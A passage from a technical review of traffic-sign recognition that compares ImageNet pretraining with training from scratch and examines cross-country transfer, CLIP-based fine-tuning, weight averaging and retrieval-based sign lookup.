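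## How much does ImageNet pretraining add to accuracy?

Almost all the networks compared so far started from ImageNet weights. To measure what those weights contribute, researchers also have to train the same network from random weights. Pretraining could raise the final accuracy, shorten training, or reduce the number of labelled images needed, and these gains are easy to confuse. If researchers train both networks for the same short time, the one that started from random weights may score lower only because it hasn't finished learning.

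The Visual Decathlon allows a direct comparison on traffic signs. Rebuffi and colleagues' network scored 97.53% on GTSRB with full fine-tuning and 96.55% when trained from scratch, a difference of about one percentage point, or 124 test images. The better recipe behind the later 99.42% result added about twice as much as the ImageNet weights had. The difference between 99.42% and 96.55% includes both gains, so it overstates the effect of pretraining.

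### Cars and aircraft

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) made a much broader comparison. They trained each of 16 network designs on each of 12 image collections, starting from both ImageNet weights and random weights. None of the collections were of traffic signs. Fine-tuning the full network from ImageNet weights was more accurate than training from random weights in 189 of the 192 combinations.

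On two of the collections, however, the advantage was very small. Stanford Cars has 8,144 training photographs in 196 classes, defined by make, model and year. Inception v4, the best network on this collection, reached 93.3% with fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. On FGVC Aircraft, which has 6,667 training photographs in 100 classes, Inception v4 reached 89.0% with fine-tuning and 88.8% from scratch.

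This is probably because ImageNet's labels do not match these tasks. ImageNet contains 12,455 pictures of cars, more than Stanford Cars does, but sorts them into only 10 broad classes such as "sports car". A network can separate those classes without learning the details that distinguish car models. Traffic signs are a more extreme case, since ImageNet has a single class for all street signs. By analogy, pretraining should add little to a sign classifier's final accuracy.

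The difference in training time was much larger. Kornblith and colleagues counted how many epochs, or passes through the training images, a network needed to reach 90% of the best odds of a correct answer, where

odds = p / (1 − p)

and p is the accuracy. If the best accuracy is 93%, the best odds are 13.3, and 90% of that corresponds to an accuracy of 92.3%, so the target is close to the final result. Fine-tuning took 26 epochs on average across the collections and training from scratch took 444, about 17 times as many. The averages hide a wide spread. The middle half of the results ran from 12 to 58 epochs for fine-tuning and from 208 to 873 for training from scratch. These are also figures for the networks and training methods of 2018.

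The same experiments showed that a network's design can be useful without its ImageNet weights. On the new collections with 10,000 or more training images, designs that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well when trained from random weights (correlation 0.86). GTSRB is well above that size. Comparing a pretrained ResNet with a different network trained from scratch therefore mixes the effect of design with the effect of starting weights.

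### Longer training and fewer images

He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, asked the same question about object detection, where a network must find and name all the objects in a scene. They trained a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone on 118,000 images from COCO, a standard detection dataset. They measured its accuracy by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both finding the objects and locating them accurately.

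| Training steps | From scratch | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Pretraining appeared to be worth 3.5 points after 180,000 steps, but the gap had disappeared after 540,000. He and colleagues point out that the pretrained network had already done a lot of training, since ImageNet pretraining typically involves about 100 passes through 1.28 million photographs. A developer who downloads the weights does not have to repeat that training, so pretraining still saves time.

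Training from scratch also needed a suitable form of normalisation. Detectors work on large images, so only a few fit into memory at once, and batch normalisation works badly with such small batches. This is much less of a problem for sign classifiers, whose input images are small.

The team then repeated the comparison with fewer training images.

| COCO training images | From scratch | From ImageNet weights |
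|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 10,000 images or more, training from scratch scored about as well as pretraining, even though the team had chosen the training settings to suit the pretrained network. With 3,500 or fewer, it scored far lower. Tuning the settings separately for the 1,000-image case raised the score from scratch only to 5.4. The network trained from scratch on 1,000 images eventually fitted them as well as the pretrained one did, so it was overfitting, and more training could not compensate for having too few labeled images.

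The threshold of somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 images does not carry over directly to other datasets. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, training from scratch on 15,000 images reached only 77.6, compared with 82.7 with pretraining. He and colleagues suspect this is because VOC has fewer categories and its images show 2.3 objects on average, compared with about 7 in COCO. Each GTSRB crop shows only one sign, and each sign appears in 30 crops.

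Reports that large networks cannot learn from small datasets need similar care. *A Systematic Evaluation of Recent Deep Learning Architectures for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2018) reports that ResNet-50 reached 84.3% on Stanford Cars when trained from scratch, but the much deeper ResNet-152 reached only 35.3%. Both trained well from ImageNet weights. The paper attributes the poor from-scratch result to the small number of photographs, but Inception v4 reached 92.7% from scratch on the same collection, so the training procedure is a more likely cause than the data. Pretraining still helps in practice, because a network that starts from good weights is less sensitive to poorly chosen settings.

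A later study of satellite images, *Do we still need ImageNet pre-training in remote sensing scene classification?* (2021), found that fine-tuning beat training from scratch in every case. The difference was about 2 points on one medium-sized collection, RESISC45, and very small on several others. This slightly weakens the conclusion from COCO, because pretraining can still add some accuracy even when there are enough images.

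### Sign networks that never saw ImageNet

Traffic signs should be easier to learn from scratch than cars because they are flat and rigid, have simple outlines and a few uniform colours, and were designed to be easy to tell apart. The winners of the 2011 competition passed 99% accuracy without pretraining, though they needed a committee of networks, and later researchers did the same with a single network.

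Arcos-García, Álvarez-García and Soria-Morillo (2017), in *Deep Neural Network for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, reached 99.71% with three convolutional layers and three spatial transformers. A spatial transformer is a small extra network that straightens and crops the image, or a feature map, before the next layer processes it. It computes six numbers, a to f, from its input. For each position (x, y) in the output, it then copies the value at position (x', y') in the input, where

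x' = ax + by + c
y' = dx + ey + f

If coordinates run from −1 to 1, setting a and e to 0.8 and the other numbers to zero enlarges the middle of the image and cuts off the border. Other values rotate, shift or slant the image. Backpropagation trains the transformers together with the rest of the network, so nobody has to mark where the sign is.

Without transformers, the same three convolutional layers scored between 98.31% and 98.81%, depending on the training algorithm. Adding a single transformer at the start raised this to between 99.09% and 99.37%. This change, which suits photographs of tilted, off-centre signs, added about as much accuracy as ImageNet weights did in the Decathlon. The 99.71% score is somewhat inflated, because the team used the 12,630 test images to choose the design, the training algorithm and the best epoch.

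Networks designed for ImageNet can also classify traffic signs accurately without ImageNet weights. Haloi (2015), in *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks*, adapted one such network, GoogLeNet, added spatial transformers and trained it from random weights. It reached 99.81% accuracy, or 99.57% with GoogLeNet's original building blocks.

In *MicronNet*, Wong, Shafiee and St. Jules (2018) searched for the number and size of filters that would minimise the network's total number of weights while keeping validation accuracy at 98.5% or higher. Their first layer mixes the three colour channels into one, which reduces the computation in the larger filters that follow. The network takes up about 1 megabyte and has about 510,000 weights, compared with about 23.6 million for a ResNet-50 with 43 outputs. MicronNet scored 98.9%, about equal to the average human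 volunteer, and took 32 milliseconds per image on a low-power embedded processor.

Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes (2022) used a plain network with three convolutional layers in *Bridging the Gap between Real and Synthetic Traffic Sign Repositories* because they wanted to study the training data. The network averaged 99.64% accuracy over five runs.

| Network trained from scratch | Weights (millions) | Input (pixels) | Accuracy on GTSRB (%) | Approximate mistakes |
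|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicronNet | 0.51 | 48 × 48 | 98.9 | 139 |
| Plain three-layer network | 2.7 | 32 × 32 | 99.64 | 45 |
| Adapted GoogLeNet | 10.5 | 128 × 128 | 99.81 | 24 |
| Three layers with spatial transformers | About 14 | 48 × 48 | 99.71 | 37 |

Three of these networks scored higher than the 99.42% from full fine-tuning in the Decathlon, so a developer can get a top GTSRB score without ImageNet. The comparison doesn't show that pretraining lowers accuracy, because the designs, input sizes and training recipes all differ.

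The remaining differences are too small to show whether pretraining helps. If all 12,630 test images were independent, an accuracy of 99.5% would have a standard error of about 0.06 points (√(0.005 × 0.995 / 12,630)). But the images show only about 421 physical signs, and a network that misreads one picture of a sign is likely to misread others. In the extreme case, where the network classifies all 30 images of a sign correctly or all 30 incorrectly, the standard error is 0.34 points. Sielemann and colleagues also describe the possible improvements on GTSRB as saturated.

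### How much time does pretraining save on signs?

The network with three spatial transformers took 355 seconds per epoch on one consumer graphics card and reached its best score in epoch 21, after about two hours. Even if ImageNet weights made this 17 times faster, they would save less than two hours per run. The saving can be larger with other networks and software. *Empirical Evaluation of Convolutional Neural Networks Prediction Time* (Fulco, Devkar and colleagues, 2017) reports training times for six networks on GTSRB images, from about six hours for the shallowest to more than 24 hours for the deeper ones.

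Counting epochs also favours large pretrained networks, because each epoch takes them more computation. MicronNet needs about 10 million multiplications per image, while ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. MicronNet trained for about 77 epochs, and ResNet-50 would use the same amount of computation in about a fifth of one epoch. Training a small network from scratch can therefore easily take less computation than retraining a large one that starts from ImageNet weights.

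The speed-up matters more to a developer who has already chosen a large network and wants to compare many settings. Arcos-García and colleagues ran 32 experiments of 15 epochs each to choose their design, which would have taken roughly 30 to 50 hours at the speeds they report.

### Small national collections

Pretraining should help most in countries with few labelled images of traffic signs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer learning based traffic sign recognition using inception-v3 model*, cite the labour of collecting training images as a reason to retrain an existing network. But results from Belgium and Croatia suggest that a few thousand images can be enough without pretraining.

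The Belgian collection that Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes used has 4,575 training images in 62 classes, or about 74 per class. The Croatian one has 4,044 in 31 classes, or about 130 per class. Their plain network, trained separately on each, scored 99.30% on the Belgian test set (about 18 mistakes in 2,520 images) and 99.71% on the Croatian one (about five in 1,784).

They made up for the small numbers with heavy augmentation, without collecting new labels. They first shifted, rotated and flipped images until each class had at least 2,000, changing the label wherever a flip turned one sign into another. During training they also varied the geometry and colours at random, so the network saw eight variations of each image in every epoch.

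ImageNet pretraining could not have fixed some of the remaining Belgian mistakes. Most of the models misread six test images from one class because the signs' designs were missing from the training images. The researchers drew the two missing designs, added them to a computer-generated training set and retrained the network, which then classified every test image in that class correctly.

Computer-generated signs may save more labelling than pretraining does. Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes also trained their network only on such images, 2,000 per class, which they made by distorting drawings of signs and placing them on plain coloured backgrounds. It correctly classified 99.25% of the real GTSRB test photographs. They had looked through the GTSRB training images to find out which designs to draw, so the method still took some human work, but far less than labelling 39,209 images.

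The traffic-sign results that favour ImageNet are harder to interpret. Gimaletdinova and colleagues fully fine-tuned a VGG-16 that made about a quarter as many mistakes as their own small network, but VGG-16 is much larger and has a different design. A VGG-16 trained from random weights on the same images would have shown how much of the gain came from ImageNet.

### The Pakistani study

Sikander and Ali (2021), in *Image Classification Using CNN For Traffic Signs In Pakistan*, used a much smaller collection and pretrained on German signs instead of ImageNet. Their network had about 125,000 weights, and they report 98% test accuracy on GTSRB, the German dataset. They then replaced the network's head and fine-tuned it on 579 images of Pakistani signs, and it scored 83%.

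German signs are a plausible source for pretraining because a network trained on them learns to recognize digits, arrows and red borders, which do not help it predict ImageNet's labels. But GTSRB is far smaller and less varied than ImageNet, so the network may learn less about changes in lighting and background. Sikander and Ali did not train the same network from ImageNet weights or from random weights, so we cannot tell from the 83% which source is better, or even whether the German signs helped.

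The score is also hard to interpret. An earlier study with 359 images had reached 41%, and Sikander and Ali attribute the improvement to the 220 images they added. But one class in their table, "Real Data", has 357 of the 579 images, and is possibly most of the older collection entered as a single class. If the test images had the same mix, labelling every image "Real Data" would score 62%. More than 20 of the 37 classes have only one image, which cannot be in both the training set and the test set. Test accuracy started at about 80%, then drifted down while training accuracy rose to about 90%, a typical sign of overfitting.

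### An experiment that varies the number of signs

Kornblith and colleagues came closest to properly testing how many labels pretraining saves, by cutting their datasets down to a few images per class. With between 47 and 800 images in total, a classifier on frozen ImageNet features did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. With more images, full fine-tuning was more accurate, and training from scratch began to catch up with it on datasets with very similar classes. On aircraft images, training from scratch matched full fine-tuning at 16 images per class.

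If traffic signs need about as many examples as aircraft, most GTSRB classes have enough to learn from scratch, with about 30 physical signs per class for training. The rarest classes may not, since the organisers kept classes with as few as nine signs across the training and test sets combined. The good result for frozen features is less likely to carry over, because they did poorly on GTSRB even with all the training images.

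There seems to be no sound experiment of this kind on traffic signs. Sheikh Soltani, Nurtas and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms in Sign Road Recognition Problem*, compared a small network of their own with an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-19 on German signs. The small network scored 79.7% on the test images and VGG-19 scored 39%. But they trained the small network for 15 epochs and VGG-19 for four. Both scores are also so far below the usual GTSRB results that something was probably wrong with the training or image preparation. They also did not vary the number of training images.

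A better experiment would train one network design on GTSRB from ImageNet weights and from random weights, using 1, 3, 10 and 30 physical signs per class where that many exist. It should count signs instead of images because 30 frames of one sign add little variety. Each version would need its own learning rate, tuned on separate validation signs, and enough epochs to stop improving. The version trained from scratch could need 17 times as many epochs. Results at the small sizes would depend heavily on which signs were chosen, so the researchers should repeat every run with several random selections. Also testing a compact network and a set of computer-generated signs would show whether either is a better use of a developer's time.

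The most useful result would be the number of signs per class at which a network trained from scratch matches the accuracy of a pretrained one. If that number were three, pretraining would save hardly any labelling, but if it were 30, ImageNet weights would be worth having for almost any national collection smaller than GTSRB.

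## Does a retrained classifier work in another country, and does the kind of pretraining matter?

In almost all the comparisons so far, researchers trained and tested a network on signs from one country. But a car can cross a border, and carmakers sell the same car model in many countries. A sign abroad may have a new design for a meaning the classifier has learned, or it may belong to a class the classifier never learned.

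### How signs differ between countries

Road signs are only partly standardised. Gan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain Few-shot In-context Learning for Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition*, note that 83 countries have signed a Vienna convention defining more than 300 types of sign, but that the signs still look somewhat different in each country. Pictograms, colours, typefaces and languages can all vary. A German warning sign is a white triangle with a red border, a Polish one is yellow inside the border, and an American one is usually a yellow diamond. Stop signs in China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia can carry words in the local language, as Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *TSCLIP*. The American no-overtaking sign has the words "Do not pass" and no pictogram.

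Even if the classifier reads a speed limit sign correctly in another country, the car can apply the wrong limit. An American speed limit of 50 means 50 miles per hour, or about 80 kilometres per hour, so the software also needs to take into account which country the car is in.

A missing class is a harder problem than a new design. A classifier can only output the classes in its training data, so a GTSRB classifier will label a sign of a 44th type as one of its 43. If a share u of the signs in the new country belong to missing classes, the classifier's accuracy there cannot exceed 1 − u (90% if one sign in ten belongs to a missing class), however good its features are.

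The gaps are large even for common signs. For TSCLIP, Zhao, Ma and colleagues selected 46 widely used classes from ten datasets. GTSRB contains only 31 of them, and the American ARTS dataset contains 27. To add the missing classes, a developer has to enlarge the classification head and train it on labelled examples.

### Austrian and German pictograms

Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, measured the effect of the pictogram alone. They used 24 prohibitory and warning signs, each in the current Austrian design, a proposed Austrian redesign and the German design. Four of the signs have no exact German equivalent, so the team assembled or borrowed pictograms for them.

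Real photographs from two countries would differ in cameras, weather and backgrounds as well as in pictograms. To rule out these other differences, the team took 14 photographs of signs on Austrian motorways and inserted every pictogram into them. They then lowered the resolution and added noise, blur, rain or another disturbance. Each image with an Austrian pictogram had a German counterpart that was identical except for the pictogram, even in its rain pattern.

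They trained a separate network on each design, using an architecture that had reached 99.66% accuracy on GTSRB. Later they trained others on several designs together. The table shows the accuracy on each design (in %), averaged over three runs.

| Trained on | Current Austrian | Proposed Austrian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.89 | 80.18 | 83.94 |
| Proposed Austrian | Not tested | 98.68 | 75.33 |
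| German | 82.03 | 77.35 | 98.85 |
| Current Austrian and German | 98.67 | 85.48 | 98.71 |
| All three | 98.48 | 98.30 | 98.51 |

The network trained on German pictograms made about 16 times as many mistakes on current Austrian ones as on German ones. A driver who knows the German signs would understand nearly all of the Austrian ones immediately. No design was harder than the others for a network trained on it, so the extra mistakes come from the change of design.

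A few classes caused most of the errors. The German-trained network recognised only 1.13% of the current Austrian signs that ban lorries with trailers, and often took them for the sign that bans all lorries. The German version of the trailer sign shows the whole lorry, while the Austrian one shows only a small part of it. Maps of which pixels influenced the network's answer suggest that it relied on the front of the lorry, which would explain the failure, though Maletzky and colleagues caution that such maps cannot prove this.

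The team found a similar pattern for pedestrian crossings. The stripes on the current Austrian sign are so thin that they nearly vanish at low resolution, and the networks trained on that design relied on the human figure instead. A network only has to separate the classes in its training set, and it may do so with a detail that another country draws differently. It is hard to predict which detail. The networks transferred better between the German and current Austrian signs than between the German and proposed Austrian signs, although people would probably find the German signs closer to the proposed design. The team could not explain this result.

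These figures probably overstate how much accuracy a German classifier would lose on a real Austrian road. The team made the images difficult on purpose, and the 24 classes exclude speed limits and stop signs, which look much alike in the two countries. All the test images also came from two of the 14 photographs. The networks were small, and the paper mentions no pretraining, so it doesn't show whether ImageNet weights would have reduced the loss of accuracy.

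The last two rows of the table show that training on more designs helps. Training on two designs raised accuracy on the third to 85.48%, from 80.18% or 77.35% with only one of them. Including the third design in training almost eliminated the drop in accuracy. When a country redesigns its signs, a developer could therefore make artificial images of the new pictograms and retrain the classifier before the signs appear on the roads.

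### A worldwide test with three kinds of pretraining

TS-1M, the worldwide collection that Zhao and colleagues published in March 2026 and later revised, allows a broader test. It combines GTSRB and other public datasets with pictures from the internet, and sorts them into 454 classes. Signs that mean the same thing and look similar share a class, whichever country they come from, while speed limits of 30 and 40 have separate classes. The collection has 1,267,558 images, 1,033,947 for training and 233,611 for testing. About 293,000 of the total are rotated, brightened, blurred or otherwise altered copies of other images.

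The team retrained 19 networks on this collection. Ten, including ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt, had been pretrained on ImageNet with its labels. Five had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs without the labels (self-supervised pretraining), and four on pictures paired with text.

Self-supervised pretraining replaces the labels with a task that the computer can set and mark automatically. In SimCLR, the software makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it. Training then makes the features of the two copies more similar to each other than to those of other photographs. If z_i and z_j are the features of the two copies, the loss is

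loss = −log { exp[s(z_i, z_j)/τ] / Σ_k exp[s(z_i, z_k)/τ] }

where s measures the similarity of two lists of features, the sum runs over the copies being compared with the first, and the constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. MoCoV3 uses a similar loss. DINO trains one network to match another network's output for a differently altered copy, while MAE and SimMIM hide parts of each picture and train the network to fill them in.

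CLIP also learns by comparing pairs, but each pair is a picture and its caption. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for the caption, and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption match. To classify a sign, the software compares its picture with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a [class name]", and chooses the most similar one. CLIP therefore needs no new classification head, and a developer can add a class by adding a text.

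Text alone is not enough for CLIP to classify traffic signs accurately. Without fine-tuning, it classified only 6.6% of the TS-1M test images correctly from the class names, and 9.7% when the texts also described the scene and the traffic rule. After fine-tuning, CLIP was the most accurate of the 19 networks in the main comparison. The table shows its accuracy (in %) beside that of two networks pretrained on ImageNet's labels.

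| Test | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 92.6 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| Target region or dataset left out of training (average) | 89.0 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| Classes with fewer than 40 test images | 83.8 | 87.8 | 92.9 |
| Crops under 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7 | 90.9 | 93.1 |

CLIP's largest lead was on rare classes, where it made fewer than half as many mistakes as ResNet-50. "Rare" is relative, though, since a class with 40 test images would have about 177 training images if the test set holds the same share of every class as it does of the whole dataset, about 18%.

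CLIP's lead on ordinary images depends on how the results are averaged. With every class weighted equally, instead of every image, CLIP scored 90.8% and ConvNeXt 90.9%, so CLIP's lead in overall accuracy must come partly from classes with many images.

### Leaving out the target country

The second row of the table is the closest to the situation of a car abroad. For each of ten target datasets, Zhao and colleagues trained every network again without that dataset. For nine of the targets, they also removed all images of the same region that came from other sources. The tenth, the Mapillary dataset, covers the whole world, so they removed only the dataset. They then tested the networks on the target's test images and calculated the average as

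average = (n_1 a_1 + … + n_10 a_10) / (n_1 + … + n_10)

where a_t is the accuracy on target t and n_t is its number of test images. Large datasets therefore influence the result more than small ones. CLIP was the most accurate network on nine of the ten targets, the exception being GTSRB.

These averages show that a classifier trained on signs from many countries can correctly classify most signs from a country missing from its training set, provided that the set includes the same classes. They do not show how well a classifier trained only on GTSRB would work abroad. Leaving out Germany still leaves Belgian, Polish and Slovenian signs in the training set, and these have much in common with German ones.

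The difference between the first and second rows also doesn't show how much accuracy a network loses in a new country, because the test images differ. ResNet-50 scored 3.6 points lower in the second row, but one row uses a mixture of all sources and the other uses ten datasets that may be easier or harder. A proper comparison would train one network with a country's signs and another without them, then test both on the same images from that country.

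Zhao and colleagues also list a higher set of cross-region scores, averaging 91.5% for ResNet-50, 93.5% for ConvNeXt and 95.8% for CLIP. In this set, ResNet-50 scored 99.94% on GTSRB. That would be about eight mistakes in 12,630 images, a third as many as the adapted GoogLeNet made after training on GTSRB itself. A network is unlikely to do this without German signs in its training data, so the higher scores probably come from networks trained on the full collection. If so, and if the test images were the same, leaving the target out of training lowered each network's average by between 2.1 and 2.5 points.

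The ordinary test may have leakage, because the team did not report keeping different images of one physical sign on the same side of the split, as it did for each original image and its altered copies. Two frames of one sign, taken a fraction of a second apart, could therefore fall on opposite sides, which would raise every network's score. Leaving out a whole dataset largely avoids this problem, so the held-out scores are more informative despite their other limits.

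### Is it the captions that help?

CLIP differs from ResNet-50 in size and training data as well as in its use of text. It has about 150 million weights, compared with 25.6 million for ResNet-50 and 50.2 million for ConvNeXt. Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million captioned pictures, over 300 times as many as in ImageNet's 1,000-class version. Some of these pictures may well have shown signs from the target countries, because the team that retrained CLIP could exclude a country only from the retraining data.

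TS-1M includes two useful groups for comparison, each made up of networks with the same design but different pretraining. One group uses ResNet-50. The other uses ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and learns how to combine information from all of them. The table gives accuracy in %.

| Design | Pretraining | Ordinary test | Rare classes | Small crops |
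|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 92.60 | 83.81 | 87.68 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR, no labels | 93.64 | 84.69 | 89.59 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCoV3, no labels | 93.85 | 84.60 | 90.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 92.44 | 83.14 | 86.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | MAE, no labels | 91.60 | 81.34 | 83.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO, no labels | 91.90 | 81.69 | 83.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, captions | 95.33 | 92.91 | 93.13 |

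Pretraining without labels was slightly better than pretraining with labels for ResNet-50 and slightly worse for the transformer. The labels therefore don't seem to matter much, which is plausible because ImageNet's labels carry almost no information about traffic signs.

The network's design made a difference of similar size. ResNeXt-50, which has about as many weights as ResNet-50 and was also pretrained on ImageNet labels, scored 94.03% on the ordinary test. ShuffleNetV2, with less than a tenth of the weights, scored 92.34%, only 0.3 points below ResNet-50. The paper gives one score per network, without repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

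CLIP's lead over the other transformers is much larger, at nearly 10 points on rare classes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because CLIP kept its text network and trained for 20 passes through the data, while the label-free networks had new heads and trained for 30. The paper also lists CLIP's image network as ViT-B/16 in one place and as ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, in another.

The other three networks pretrained on pictures and text did worse than CLIP, which is some evidence that captions were not the main reason for its success. On the ordinary test, BLIP scored 94.5%, BLIP-2 94.3% and LLaVA 94.1%, all close to ConvNeXt. But they may have done worse for reasons unrelated to captions, since the team froze the image networks of BLIP-2 and LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues say that design, pretraining data and retraining method also differ, and that their results do not establish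 the link with text as the only cause.

The texts can also cause errors. CLIP scored 95.5% when the team fine-tuned and tested it with class names alone. When they tested the same network on the same images with longer texts that described the scene and the rule, it scored only 67.4%. After fine-tuning with the longer texts, it scored 95.8% with them. A developer should therefore treat the texts as part of the classifier and retest it after any change in wording.

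LLaVA reached 96.98% accuracy, the highest in the study, after fine-tuning with the longer texts. It has about 7 billion weights and processed 8 images per second on a powerful graphics card, compared with 294 for CLIP and 434 for ResNet-50. CLIP is therefore more realistic than LLaVA for use in a car.

These results don't show how much pretraining helps in another country, because all 19 networks were pretrained. With a million sign images to learn from, a ConvNeXt that started from random weights might do nearly as well as the pretrained one. Training one would show how much ImageNet weights help, and whether they help more on foreign signs than on familiar ones.

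### Averaging old and new weights

TSCLIP, a method from an earlier paper by the same research group, repeatedly mixes CLIP's original weights back into the network during fine-tuning. The aim is to limit the feature distortion that full fine-tuning can cause.

The method builds on an existing one, Wise-FT, which averages the weights once after fine-tuning has finished:

θ = α θ_original + (1 − α) θ_fine-tuned

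Here θ stands for all the network's weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, a weight that fine-tuning changed from 1.0 to 2.0 becomes 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.7. The result is a single network, so running it in the car takes no more computation than running the fine-tuned one.

TSCLIP averages after every pass through the training data and then continues training from the averaged weights:

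θ_new = β θ_original + (1 − β) θ_trained

The share β changes during training according to

β = [1 + cos(πt / 2T)] / (2γ) × (L_trained + L_original) / L_original

where t is the current pass, T is the total number of passes, and γ is a constant that the developer chooses. L_trained is the current training loss, and L_original is the loss of the original CLIP on validation images. The cosine term makes β shrink over time. The losses adjust it further, so that more of the original network returns when the trained one is still doing badly.

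With γ = 5, which worked best, β starts at 0.2 × (1 + L_trained/L_original) and ends at 0.1 × (1 + L_trained/L_original), using the losses at each point. If the training loss is half the original network's loss at the start and a tenth of it at the end, β falls from 0.30 to 0.11. With γ = 1, β starts at 1 or more, which discards what the network has just learned, and the team found that accuracy fell.

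To test the method on new countries, Zhao and colleagues trained on two datasets at a time, using the 46 shared classes, and tested on the other eight. The table shows their reported averages, which are not simple means of the eight scores.

| Method | Trained on China and Slovenia (%) | Trained on Russia and the United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 51.94 | 65.17 |
| Best pretrained Swin transformer | 61.13 | 67.75 |
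| CLIP without fine-tuning | 19.64 | 21.13 |
| CLIP with a linear probe | 22.22 | 22.91 |
| CLIP with full fine-tuning | 72.30 | 79.60 |
| CLIP with Wise-FT | 74.42 | 80.32 |
| TSCLIP | 76.95 | 81.38 |

Most of the improvement over ResNet-50 came from using CLIP with ordinary full fine-tuning. TSCLIP's averaging and longer texts added 4.7 points in the first experiment and 1.8 in the second. When the team added the parts one at a time, the longer texts added 0.8 points over Wise-FT, and the repeated averaging added another 2.3.

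The linear probe did hardly better than CLIP without any fine-tuning, although it had labelled signs to learn from. The team trained all the CLIP-based methods for ten passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00003, which may be too little training for a new classification head. The low score is therefore poor evidence that frozen CLIP features are useless for signs.

Scores also varied widely between countries, so a good average does not guarantee a good score in a particular country. After training on Chinese and Slovenian signs, TSCLIP classified 87.1% of the German signs correctly but only 53.7% of the American ones. ResNet-50 scored 60.0% and 21.2%. On Belgian signs, CLIP with full fine-tuning scored slightly lower than ResNet-50 (73.7% against 74.4%), despite its large lead on average.

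Training on more images did not necessarily help. The Russian and American datasets together have about 71,500 images in the shared classes, four times as many as the Chinese and Slovenian datasets combined. Both experiments share six test datasets. After training on the larger pair, ResNet-50 did better on three of them (Germany, Turkey and the worldwide Mapillary set) and worse on the other three (Iran, India and Belgium).

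Training on a variety of sign designs seems to matter more than the kind of pretraining. ResNet-50 scored 52% and 65% on unfamiliar datasets after training on two datasets, but 89.0% in the TS-1M experiment, where it had trained on nearly everything except the target dataset. The classes and test images differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it is far larger than any difference between kinds of pretraining in TS-1M. It is also consistent with the Austrian result, where adding a second design to the training data made the third easier to recognise. CLIP's lead over ResNet-50 was 20 points with the Chinese and Slovenian training data and only 4.5 points in TS-1M, so the kind of pretraining probably matters most to a developer who has signs from only one or two countries.

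It is unclear whether weight averaging would work as well for a network pretrained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP can compare pictures with the names of signs before fine-tuning, so the original and fine-tuned networks perform the same task. An ImageNet network has no outputs for signs until it gets a new head. A developer could average the backbone weights and then retrain the head, but neither TSCLIP nor TS-1M tests this.

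### Looking up the design instead of retraining

Some signs are so rare that collecting training images is impractical in any country. One American dataset has 4,042 images of speed limit signs but only 25 of "No Parking Anytime". *SignRAG* (Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by comparing each sign with the official designs, without training a network on signs.

The system uses a database of the 303 regulatory signs in Ohio's traffic manual. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that handles both images and text, wrote a description of each design, and another model turned each description into a list of 3,072 numbers. To identify a sign in a picture from the road, the system describes it in the same way and retrieves the five designs with the most similar descriptions. A language model then compares these five with the description of the sign and picks one. To add a new sign, the developer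 only has to add its official design to the database.

On clean images of the 303 designs, the system chose the right one 95.6% of the time, averaged over five runs. Gemini and a version of GPT-5 scored below 10% when the team asked them to name the signs directly. The 95.6% is close to a best case, because the team tested the system on the same reference images used to build the database.

The team also collected 181 examples of 20 types of sign on 72 miles of Ohio roads. The correct design was among the five candidates for 96.5% of these examples, but the final answer was right for only 82.5%. Most errors therefore occurred in choosing between similar candidates, after the search had found the right one.

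For speed limits, SignRAG also solves an easier problem than a GTSRB classifier does. Its descriptions replace specific numbers with phrases such as "two-digit number", so one database entry covers every speed limit. The system outputs the official code for a speed limit sign. A separate step would have to read the number, which is the part people found hardest on GTSRB.

Gan and colleagues applied a similar idea to signs from different countries. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of each country's standard designs and then used them to identify signs in photographs. It correctly classified 89% of 100 German images, 91% of 125 Belgian ones, 82% of 68 from Sapporo and 93% of 33 from Yokohama. With so few images, a few different answers would change these percentages noticeably. The German score is well below the 99% that small networks reach after training on GTSRB, but the method needed no labelled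 German signs.

SignRAG took four seconds per image on average and up to 32 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 110 metres in four seconds, so it could pass the sign before SignRAG identified it. Zhu and colleagues recommend their system for processing recorded images, where a delay does no harm. A carmaker could use it to find and label rare foreign signs in recordings, then check the labels and retrain a faster classifier on them.

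## How well does it cope with darkness, bad weather, blur and covered signs?

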